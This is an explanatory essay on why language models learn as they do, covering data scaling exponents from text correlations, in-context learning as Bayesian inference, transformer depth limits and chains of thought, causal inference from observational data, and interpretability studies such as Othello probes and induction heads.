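The other property is how quickly correlations fade with distance. For each distance n, we can build a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each cell holds the frequency with which two tokens occur n places apart, minus the frequency expected if they were unrelated. (PMI compares the same two frequencies as a ratio.) The table's largest singular value measures the strength of its strongest pattern and falls roughly as n^(−β). If β is 0.88, doubling the distance nearly halves that strength.

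As with the artificial grammars, sampling noise hides the fainter patterns. With P tokens of training data, the noise is proportional to 1/√P. The pattern at distance n becomes detectable when n^(−β) is larger than the noise, which requires P to exceed a constant times n^(2β). For β = 0.88, detecting a pattern at twice the distance takes about 3.4 times as much data. The longest distance the model can use, n*, therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)).

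Suppose the model makes good use of every token within this distance and no use of anything beyond it. The excess loss is then whatever uncertainty remains at distance n*:

excess loss ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

In the example, 3.4 times as much data doubles the usable context, and this removes 20% of the excess loss.

The derivation fails if the model is slow to learn from nearby tokens. Its mistakes at short range would then add more to the loss than ignoring distant text does, and the exponent would depend on the learning method as well as on the language. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this by measuring the loss on predictions based on up to 12 tokens of context. That loss approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell, as the theory requires.

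### Testing the prediction

Cagnetta and colleagues ran the tests on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Correlations are easy to compute by counting, but entropies are hard to compute this way because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. The researchers therefore trained models on more and more data and measured γ where the loss for a given context length had stopped improving. Several types of model, including one that is not a transformer, gave similar values, so γ seems to be a property of the text.

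They then compared the predicted exponents with the learning curves of models trained from scratch. Most of these models had about 100 million parameters, and the experimenters checked that larger ones would not have done better. The ranges for the fitted exponents are 95% confidence intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (entropy) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
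| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted exponent, first 5 points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted exponent, first 12 points (TinyStories) or 8 (WikiText) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The match is good for a prediction with no constants adjusted to fit the learning curves. On TinyStories, the match gets worse as the fit includes larger datasets. The theory predicts some of this, because a model can't use text from outside its context window no matter how much data it trains on.

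A more demanding test plots loss against the amount of data separately for each context length n. These curves start far apart, but if the theory is right, they should coincide when the amount of data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. They did line up closely on both collections. However, for a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, they lined up best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88, and this discrepancy remains unexplained.

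To halve its excess loss, a model needs about 42 times as much data on TinyStories (2^(1/0.185)) and about 136 times as much on WikiText. On TinyStories, that halving requires only about 8.4 times as much usable context, but the correlations at that distance are so weak that detecting them takes about 42 times as much data.

I would treat these multiples as rough. -

### What the tests leave open

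The formula applies to excess loss, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted both γ and the learning curves to the total loss, without subtracting a floor. This affects both the predicted and the measured exponents, so they could match even if both are too low. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on educational web pages, included a floor in the fit, and found a data exponent of about 0.51. Different text and smaller networks may explain part of the difference, but 42 and 136 could well be overestimates.

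The experiments also reached only a few tens of tokens of usable context, about the length of a few sentences. Frontier models have context windows of 100,000 tokens or more and train on trillions of tokens. On WikiText, the correlations stop following a single power law at around 32 tokens, so the measured β applies only to shorter distances. If β or γ differs at the scale of chapters, the exponent will differ too. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local description whose slope may differ between ranges.

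Some evidence suggests that the same kind of learning continues at longer distances. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measures how much context a model needs to predict each token nearly as well as it can with the full text. The more context a token needed, the later in training models learned it, and this pattern held beyond 256 tokens of context. This is evidence for the order of learning that the theory predicts, but not for its exponents.

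### Rare skills instead of distant words

The best-known alternative is that models learn many separate skills, starting with the ones they need most often. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) call these skills quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure such as adding two numbers, and the model has either learned it or not.

Suppose the k-th most common skill is useful in a share of the training examples proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and that every skill takes the same number of relevant examples to learn. With α = 1, the tenth skill comes up a hundredth as often as the first, so it takes a hundred times as much data to learn. A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on the rarer ones, and these errors add an excess loss proportional to 1/n^α. With α = 1, a hundred times as much data therefore gives ten times as many skills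 and a tenth of the excess loss. In general, the data exponent is α/(α+1).

To show that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed such a law. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether three particular digits included an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned individual puzzles quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss fell smoothly.

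In real language, however, loss on a single token usually improved at several model sizes, which suggests that most predictions draw on more than one skill. The researchers automatically grouped a language model's predictions into skills and found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the required law, but they call this result tentative. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

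*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a more general version, in which a feature's importance need not be proportional to its frequency. The data exponent is larger when importance falls off more steeply, because the features the model hasn't seen yet matter less, and smaller when frequency falls off more steeply, because those features take longer to turn up. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the uneven frequencies from a model in which data points form clusters of very different sizes, and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

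These explanations may be compatible with the context theory. Using a clue from three pages back could be a rare skill. But the context theory is easier to test, because researchers can measure β and γ without first deciding what counts as a skill.

### Smooth surfaces and random walks

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that data lie close to a surface, or manifold, with a fairly small number of dimensions d. Photographs of a face, for example, contain millions of pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, such as the angle of the head and the lighting. A network approximates a function on this surface by dividing it into patches, and smaller patches give smaller errors.

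With N parameters, the width of a patch shrinks as N^(−1/d), because the patches have to cover all d dimensions. A flat patch misses a curved surface by an amount proportional to the square of the patch's width, and squaring that error gives a loss proportional to N^(−4/d). With 40 dimensions, the loss falls as N^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many parameters. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the argument to the amount of data. The argument is a natural explanation for images but is less convincing for text, because tokens are separate symbols and, as Barkeshli and colleagues note, there is no obvious surface for them to lie on.

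Barkeshli and colleagues also show that loss can follow a power law even when the data contain no power law. They trained a transformer to predict the next step of random walks on a network of 8,192 points, with about 53,000 links between randomly chosen pairs. The walks visit no point much more often than the others, and correlations between steps fade exponentially. The loss still fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75.

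Only the current town affects the next one, so a longer context is useless here, and the loss must be falling because the model estimates each road's probability more accurately. This doesn't refute the theory based on context, but it does make a power law in the loss weak evidence for any particular explanation. A result from Barkeshli and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the theory. They trained models on increasingly realistic text, from sequences generated using only the frequencies of token pairs up to real web pages. The data exponent stayed at around 0.5 throughout, although the long-range structure changed a great deal. Their models had a context of at most 100 tokens, which may have hidden some of the effect of that structure.

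Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponent is always about 1/3 in large, well-trained language models. They attribute this to softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. As a model becomes confident and correct, each adjustment to its parameters gets smaller, and the loss falls in proportion to one over the cube root of training time. In their account, the data affect only the constant that multiplies this power law. Exponents fitted to four of the open Pythia language models ranged from 0.31 to 0.37. Liu and Gore suggest that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 describe early training, before predictions become confident.

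The disagreement affects whether developers should expect to gain from training on the same text again. If the limit is the number of training steps, as Liu and Gore believe, a developer could keep reducing the loss by repeating the text. If the limit is sampling noise, repetition won't help much, because the faint patterns will still be hard to distinguish from the noise. The skills account gives a similar answer because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) observes, repeating a corpus adds no new rare skills.

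### Diminishing returns without a wall

All of these exponents imply diminishing returns, but returns diminish much faster for some than for others. The table shows how much more data is needed to reduce the part of the excess loss that comes from limited data, if nothing else changes.

| Data exponent | Source | To halve the excess | To halve it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141 | Cagnetta and colleagues, WikiText | 136 times | 18,600 times |
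| 0.185 | Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | 42 times | 1,800 times |
| 0.28 | Hoffmann and colleagues | 12 times | 140 times |
| 0.33 | Liu and Gore | 8 times | 64 times |
| 0.37 | Besiroglu and colleagues | 7 times | 44 times |
| 0.51 | Barkeshli and colleagues | 4 times | 15 times |

Even on the steepest of these curves, each halving removes only half as much loss as the one before and takes several times as much data. But no row contains a dataset size at which progress stops, because on each curve, multiplying the data by a given factor always reduces loss by the same proportion. A developer might run out of text or money, but those limits would not appear in the curve.

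For more data to stop improving prediction, the underlying pattern would have to end. Correlations would have to vanish beyond some distance in the theory based on context, or the list of skills would have to run out in the theory based on skills. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) analyzes a mathematical model in which the loss levels off where the power law in the data ends. A fixed context window can have a similar effect, because a model that has learned all it can from the text in its window gains little from more data.

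So far, the structure in language appears to extend beyond short distances. According to *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), neighbouring tokens share about 2 bits of information, and tokens 512 places apart still share between 0.1 and 0.5 bits. Scheibner and colleagues also found that longer context was still improving predictions at 10,000 characters.

Changing the learning method can also move a model onto a better curve. Cagnetta and colleagues note that in simple artificial languages, convolutional networks can achieve a better exponent than transformers because they reuse what they learn in one position everywhere else. The researchers leave open whether some method could do the same for real language. One candidate is the prediction of hidden symbols that Korchinski and colleagues studied. A method can also help without changing the exponent. At an exponent of 0.185, halving the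 constant in front of the power law has the same effect as using 42 times as much data. A record of loss over time, such as OpenAI's, reflects better methods as well as growth in data and computing power, so we can't infer a data exponent from it.

A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. In the experiment with 500 puzzles, the average loss barely changed when a network went from guessing at a rare puzzle to solving it. A language model's average loss might also barely change when it learns to complete "2534 + 7261 =", since sums like this make up a tiny part of the text it has to predict.

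## Theory: when learned patterns can replace explicit inference

In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks learn only by adjusting parameters to fit frequencies, while people can also construct theories by "framing hypotheses and evaluating them against evidence". Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, points out that weighing hypotheses against evidence is itself partly statistical, so a network might be able to learn it from examples. Theorists have found settings where this works, but they have also found that a single pass through a network has too few steps for some long derivations, and that data from passive observation can't settle most questions about cause and effect.

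### Inferring a task from examples

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) describe a prompt that begins with "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". GPT-3 then completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" rather than "a physicist".

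One explanation is that the model does something equivalent to Bayesian inference. This method starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicts each new piece of evidence.

Suppose every document in a corpus describes several people. In four fifths of the documents, an occupation follows each name 90% of the time and a nationality follows it 10% of the time. In the other fifth, the "nationality documents", these percentages are reversed. At the start of a document, the chance that a nationality follows the first name is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. "Albert Einstein was German" is nine times as likely in a nationality document, so reading it raises the odds that the document is of that kind from 1:4 to 9:4. A second sentence giving Gandhi's nationality raises the odds to 81:4, a probability of about 95%.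 The chance that a nationality follows "Marie Curie was" is now 86%.

A model with the lowest possible loss on this corpus has to output 26% in the first case and 86% in the second. Training therefore pushes the model towards the results of Bayesian inference, even though the corpus doesn't label the two kinds of document. The kind of document is a latent variable, like the topics and grammatical symbols in the artificial languages described earlier.

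Real prompts are a harder case because they don't look like ordinary documents. A biography, for example, rarely goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues studied artificial documents in which one latent concept controls how each hidden state leads to the next. They proved that with enough examples the prediction becomes the best possible, if each example gives more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples take away. Longer examples help because both the question and the answer carry evidence. The proof assumes that the model fits its pretraining data exactly and that the concept behind the prompt appeared in that data.

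To test this, Xie and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose as they put more examples in the prompt. It did not rise for models trained on a single concept, or on random sequences that included every possible transition between tokens. It also did not rise when the prompts came from five new concepts.

Some results don't fit ideal inference well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, although the order of independent evidence shouldn't matter. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers reached the same loss on the pretraining data, but their accuracy on prompts was 81% and 85%. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a slightly higher loss but an accuracy of 96%. The theory can't explain these differences because it assumes a perfect fit to the data.

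Some evidence suggests that the account extends further. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a Bayesian model of in-context learning for large language models. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which transformers behaved like a Bayesian predictor even on function classes absent from pretraining. Failure on new concepts is therefore not inevitable, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might cope with a new concept by combining familiar operations, such as copying and reordering.

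### Training on simulated problems

Engineers can also train a network to do Bayesian inference on purpose. They write a program that generates problems, hide part of each one, and train the network to predict the hidden part. The result is called a prior-data fitted network (PFN), and the program serves as its prior.

Suppose the program simulates coins. Half of them are fair and half land heads 80% of the time. When a simulated sequence begins with three heads, the fourth toss is also heads 74% of the time. A statistician would get this figure from Bayes' rule. Three heads make the biased coin about four times as likely as the fair one, so the probability that the coin is biased is about 0.80, and the probability of another head is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5. The network can learn to output 74% just by training on many sequences. This is amortised inference, in which the network does the work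 once in training and reuses it for each new sequence.

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to tables of data, such as a spreadsheet of patients with some diagnoses missing. Its simulator draws a random network of causes and effects, feeds noise in at the top, and passes it along links that each apply some function, such as a small decision tree. It then picks some variables as columns and another as the target to predict. It also adds complications such as missing values, so that the model learns to handle them.

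The resulting system, TabPFN, trained for two weeks on around 100 million of these artificial tables. When given a whole real table as a prompt, it fills in the missing targets in a single pass without adjusting its parameters.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets, each with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled the scores on each dataset so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 1. With default settings, TabPFN averaged 0.939 on classification, and CatBoost, the strongest conventional method, averaged 0.752. Tuning raised these scores to 0.952 and 0.822. TabPFN also did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest conventional methods did after four hours of tuning.

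This scale can make small differences look large, and CatBoost still won on some datasets. On medical data, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that older methods perform just as well. Even so, a network trained on invented tables is at least competitive with methods that statisticians have refined for decades, so learned patterns can replace explicit inference on this kind of problem.

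### When the problem lies outside the family

Suppose the coin network is given a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After 100 tosses with 20 heads, exact Bayesian inference would lead to the conclusion that the coin is fair, because that hypothesis fits the data better than the only alternative. The predicted probability of heads would be 50%, and further tosses would strengthen the wrong conclusion. The correct hypothesis has a prior of zero, so no amount of evidence can raise its probability.

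The network might do better or worse than that. A fair coin gives 20 or fewer heads in 100 tosses less than once in a billion tries, so training would have included almost no such sequences, and the network's output could be nearly anything. The network can be wrong because the prior leaves out the truth, which would make exact inference wrong too, or because the network approximates exact inference badly on inputs that were rare in training.

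A statistician who got this result would probably notice that both hypotheses fit very badly and think of a third. Inventing a new hypothesis is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by constructing a theory. Engineers can instead widen the family of hypotheses in advance, as Hollmann and colleagues did by greatly varying the structure of their tables. But ruling out the wrong hypotheses usually takes more data when the family is larger.

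Engineers who train a PFN know what data they simulated, but a language model's prior comes from its corpus, and Xie and colleagues note how hard it is to check whether a large corpus contains a given task. When a language model solves a problem that seems new, we often can't tell whether the problem was outside the family of tasks it learned from.

### A fixed number of steps per token

TabPFN answers after one pass through its layers, as a language model does when it doesn't use a chain of thought. A longer input gives a transformer more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. Information can therefore move through at most L sequential steps in a model with L layers, as *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains.

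*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from an earlier proof that a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow as a power of the input length, and each gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. The proof assumes that the model stores its numbers to limited precision.

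The usual example of a problem that seems to lie outside TC⁰ is working out the combined effect of a long list of permutations. Put five objects in a row and allow two moves. R takes the first object to the end of the row, and S swaps the first two. Here is the effect of R, S, R, S:

| Move | Row after the move |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| R | B C D E A |
| S | C B D E A |
| R | B D E A C |
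| S | D B E A C |

The order of the moves matters. R, R, S, S contains the same moves but ends with C D E A B, so counting how often each move occurs isn't enough.

A model that answers at once can save steps by combining moves in pairs. R followed by S always moves the third object to the front, leaves the second in place, and sends the first to the end. Both halves of the list have this effect, so applying it twice turns A B C D E into C B D E A and then D B E A C. Combining four moves this way takes two rounds, eight take three, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but it eventually exceeds any fixed number of layers.

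Some tasks have a shortcut that avoids this growth. Whether a row of digits contains an even number of ones depends only on how many there are, and circuits in TC⁰ can count. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for composing permutations of five objects. This task is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ circuits could do it, they could do everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. The limit on transformers therefore depends on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

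Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis, another unproven complexity assumption, is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, lists some of the many hardness results that researchers had derived from the hypothesis. The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November did separate two algebraic complexity classes, but Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

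The general conclusion would hold even if TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, unless TC⁰ also equaled the much larger class P. P contains the problems that ordinary computers can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal also discuss a problem that is among the hardest in P, deciding whether a set of simple if–then rules leads to a contradiction. A transformer could solve it in one pass at every input length only if TC⁰ contained all of P.

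The limit matters less for problems of moderate size. If each round of pairing takes a layer or two, a model with several dozen layers has enough depth for a million moves. The theory shows that no single model can answer correctly at every length without writing down intermediate steps, but it doesn't show that a model this deep must fail on a list of 1,000.

### Writing down the intermediate results

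With a chain of thought, the model can write out the rows in the table. Once it has written "B C D E A", it needs only that row and the next move to produce "C B D E A". A thousand moves take a thousand such steps, each easy for a few layers. Each new row goes back into the network as input, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the chain.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove how much written steps help a transformer. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is small, and they know of no specific problem that becomes solvable. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can imitate any machine that reads one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can solve the permutation task with 120 states, one for each order of five objects. If the number of steps can grow as any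 power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Each token the transformer writes corresponds to one step of the machine, and attention retrieves what earlier steps stored. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer. They warn that running a large model for so many steps would probably be impractical. For example, an algorithm that takes n² steps would need 100 million tokens on an input of length 10,000.

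Writing more tokens is not enough if the tokens carry no information. He et al. prove that if a finished chain is replaced with filler, or with a copy of the question, the model can do no better than the best fixed-depth circuit, so it can only guess on long lists of permutations.

They then trained small transformers to multiply permutations drawn from a set of 60, so a random guess is right one time in 60. Models that wrote the running result after every permutation solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 permutations. When the running results were erased before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained to write fewer running results than there were permutations did not solve the task.

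The same experiment on real mathematics is harder to interpret. He and colleagues erased the chains of open reasoning models on two sets of maths problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. These models clearly rely on their chains, but nobody knows how well a single pass could do on such problems, so the fall doesn't prove that the problems require a chain. Shuffling the sentences of a chain didn't reduce accuracy, probably because the models could still read the answer in it. Shuffling the individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing the chain.

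### What training finds

Merrill and Sabharwal choose their transformers' parameters by hand, so their proof shows that a transformer can represent these procedures, but not whether gradient descent would find them. An impossibility result is stronger in this respect, because training cannot find parameters that solve a problem in one pass if none exist.

A task that a model can compute may still be hard to learn. A fixed-depth circuit can determine whether a string has an even number of ones by counting them, yet this is hard to learn from answers alone. Working through a series of permutations requires too much depth for a single pass, but each step is easy to learn if the examples include every intermediate row.

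Without chains of thought, the small transformers that He and colleagues trained were accurate on short lists, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length. Models with more layers stayed accurate on longer lists. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training can teach transformers chains of thought that carry over to longer problems. Such proofs are valuable because human text often leaves out the intermediate steps, so a model may have to discover some of them, for instance through RL that rewards correct answers.

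A learned procedure can be broadly correct and still fail on long problems. Suppose a model gets each row of the permutation task right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing 1,000 moves without an error is about 37%, whereas an ordinary computer program would make practically no errors. Knowing that a suitable procedure exists therefore gives researchers little idea of how far a trained model can follow it, so they have to measure that with controlled tests.

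The steps in a chain of thought may also be less reliable when the content is unfamiliar. Freeborn proposes that deep networks usually learn many fragments of competence, each reliable in its own area, rather than a few principles that apply everywhere. If that is right, a chain of thought could go wrong when it moves from a familiar area to an unfamiliar one. Explicit inference avoids this problem because its steps stay valid whatever their subject.

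### What observation leaves open

More layers and longer chains don't help when the data leave the answer open. Consider two variables, X and Y, that are each 1 half the time and agree 80% of the time:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 40% | 10% |
| X = 1 | 10% | 40% |

One possibility is that X causes Y. In that case, X is a fair coin toss, and Y copies it with probability 0.8. If someone sets X to 1, Y will be 1 with probability 0.8.

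The other possibility is that Y causes X, so Y is the coin toss and X copies it. Setting X to 1 by hand overrides the copying and has no effect on Y, which is still 1 with probability 0.5. In the same way, moving a barometer's needle to "rain" doesn't cause rain, however well the needle normally predicts it.

Both possibilities produce the same table. A model that has perfectly learned the table predicts Y from X with the lowest possible loss, 0.72 bits, but it has no basis for choosing between 0.8 and 0.5, however many more observations it gets. A hidden third variable that influences both X and Y could also produce this table, and in that case the answer would again be 0.5.

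The causal hierarchy theorem extends this point to nearly all systems of causes and effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question: what to expect after observing something, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. According to the theorem, complete data from one level almost always leave some questions at the next level unanswered. Extra assumptions about how the causes work can sometimes make those questions answerable.

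Pearl concluded that a system trained only to fit observed data cannot get beyond the lowest level of his causal hierarchy, whatever its training objective. This would apply to language models if their data were purely observational. But *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people write about experiments, and the results are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about them.

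Suppose a model reads that someone set X to 1 twenty times and that Y was then 1 sixteen times. This result is about 47 times as likely if X causes Y as if Y causes X. If nobody had set X, twenty observations with the same values would be equally likely either way. A model can also read a plain statement that X causes Y, or an explanation of why. This only works for experiments that people have done and reported accurately.

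In other cases, a model would have to run its own experiment. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether passive training can teach a model to do this. Their simulated systems had five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. An expert changed each variable in turn to find out what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A transformer-based agent learned only by imitating recordings of the expert.

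D never influenced E in the training episodes, even indirectly, but in the tests it was the strongest influence on E, and the agent had to discover this by intervening itself. The agent achieved close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whatever had given the highest value before. In a version with ten variables, the agent also learned to experiment only on the five marked as relevant, even for combinations it had never encountered.

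The researchers gave a similar task to Chinchilla, which had been trained only to predict text. In each episode, the model had to work out which property of an object (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples that covered just two of these properties. Chinchilla could identify the third by experiment only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

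These experiments used small systems with a handful of variables and no feedback loops, and the recordings demonstrated a good strategy from start to finish. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to give more robust results. Their agent also had to intervene during the test, because watching was not enough. A language model that only answers questions can suggest an experiment but can't find out the result, while one that can run code can change a line, rerun the program and check what happened.

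## Inspection: what trained networks have stored

Theorems about what a network could learn don't show what any particular network has learned. To find out, researchers can record every number inside an open model as it runs, change some of them, and run the model again. The numbers are hard to interpret because a representation in a large model is a list of thousands of them, all unlabelled.

One method is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some variable from a model's representations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the representations contain that information, but the model may never use it. Even a network with random parameters preserves much of its input, and a probe can detect this.

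An intervention tests whether a network uses its representation of a variable. Researchers change the representation so that it stands for a different value of the variable, run the rest of the network, and check whether the output changes to match. If it does, the representation affects the output on the inputs they tried, although the network may also produce the same output in other ways.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

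In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games without giving it the rules or the board. Each game was written only as a list of the squares played, and the moves were random but legal, so there was no strategy to learn.

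On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues trained a model without any games that began with one particular opening move, which make up a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe using a linear formula got more than 20% of squares wrong. A slightly more flexible one got as few as 1.7% wrong, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got about 26% wrong.

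The researchers adjusted the representation until the probe read one disc as having changed colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if they had stayed the same. The intervention worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. No training game could have included those positions, so the model must have been computing its moves from the board it represented.

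A failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing, because the probe may have been trained to predict the wrong variable. The linear probe had failed for this reason. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, pointed out that the model predicts moves for black and white in turn, so it might represent discs as "mine" and "yours". A linear probe for those categories was up to 99.6% accurate, and adding a single vector to the model's representation at each layer was enough to change how the model represents a disc's colour.

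Nanda and colleagues also found what looks like a shortcut. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, the remaining empty squares are more likely to all be legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet changing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions, which suggests that it uses both the board and the simpler rule at once.

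*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and also found evidence of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer model. Much of the board may be easy to estimate from the list of moves, which is another reason to trust the interventions more than the probes.

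### A rule for copying

A network can also store a procedure. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Anthropic, 2022) describes the best-known early example, the induction head. Suppose "Zelda Morvane" appears once in a story, and "Zelda" appears again much later. Two attention operations in different layers let the network predict "Morvane". The earlier one records in each token's representation which token came before it, so the representation of "Morvane" shows that it followed "Zelda". At the second "Zelda", the later one finds the position with that record and copies the token there into the prediction.

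The rule is that if B followed A before, it will probably follow A again. It works for names that never appeared in the training data because it doesn't depend on what A and B are. This shows that training on frequencies can produce an operation that doesn't depend on how frequent its content is, though the operation is far from logical deduction because its guesses can be wrong.

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes the 2022 work as exploring the bolder hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning. Later experiments support this for repeated sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when all the induction heads were disabled in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the models' predictions of artificial sequences fell to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters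 did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. It is less clear how much induction heads contribute when a model has to infer a task rather than detect a repetition.

Researchers can also now explain how this circuit forms, at least in a simplified transformer. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameter space, and found that three of those dimensions account for the induction head. The training time before an induction head appeared grew with the square of the context length.

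### Tracing a chain of steps

In a large model, a single neuron (one of the numbers that a layer computes) usually plays a part in several unrelated tasks, so researchers can't simply read off what it does. To get around this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a substitute for parts of the network. The substitute is made of 30 million "features". Only a few are active on any input, and many match a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features strengthen which others. Because the graph describes the substitute, they then tested it by intervening in the original model.

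Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step, Texas, that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output, and not only on a memorised sentence. The researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps.

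In a medical example, the model did something closer to inferring a latent variable. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active though the prompt never mentioned it. When researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which would fit a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts.

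These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. It can show that a model sometimes reasons in two steps within a single pass, but not how often.

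*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a way to read intermediate concepts without building a new graph for every prompt. The method calculates how a small change to a representation would affect the words a model produces, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives a list of words that the representation tends to make the model say. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

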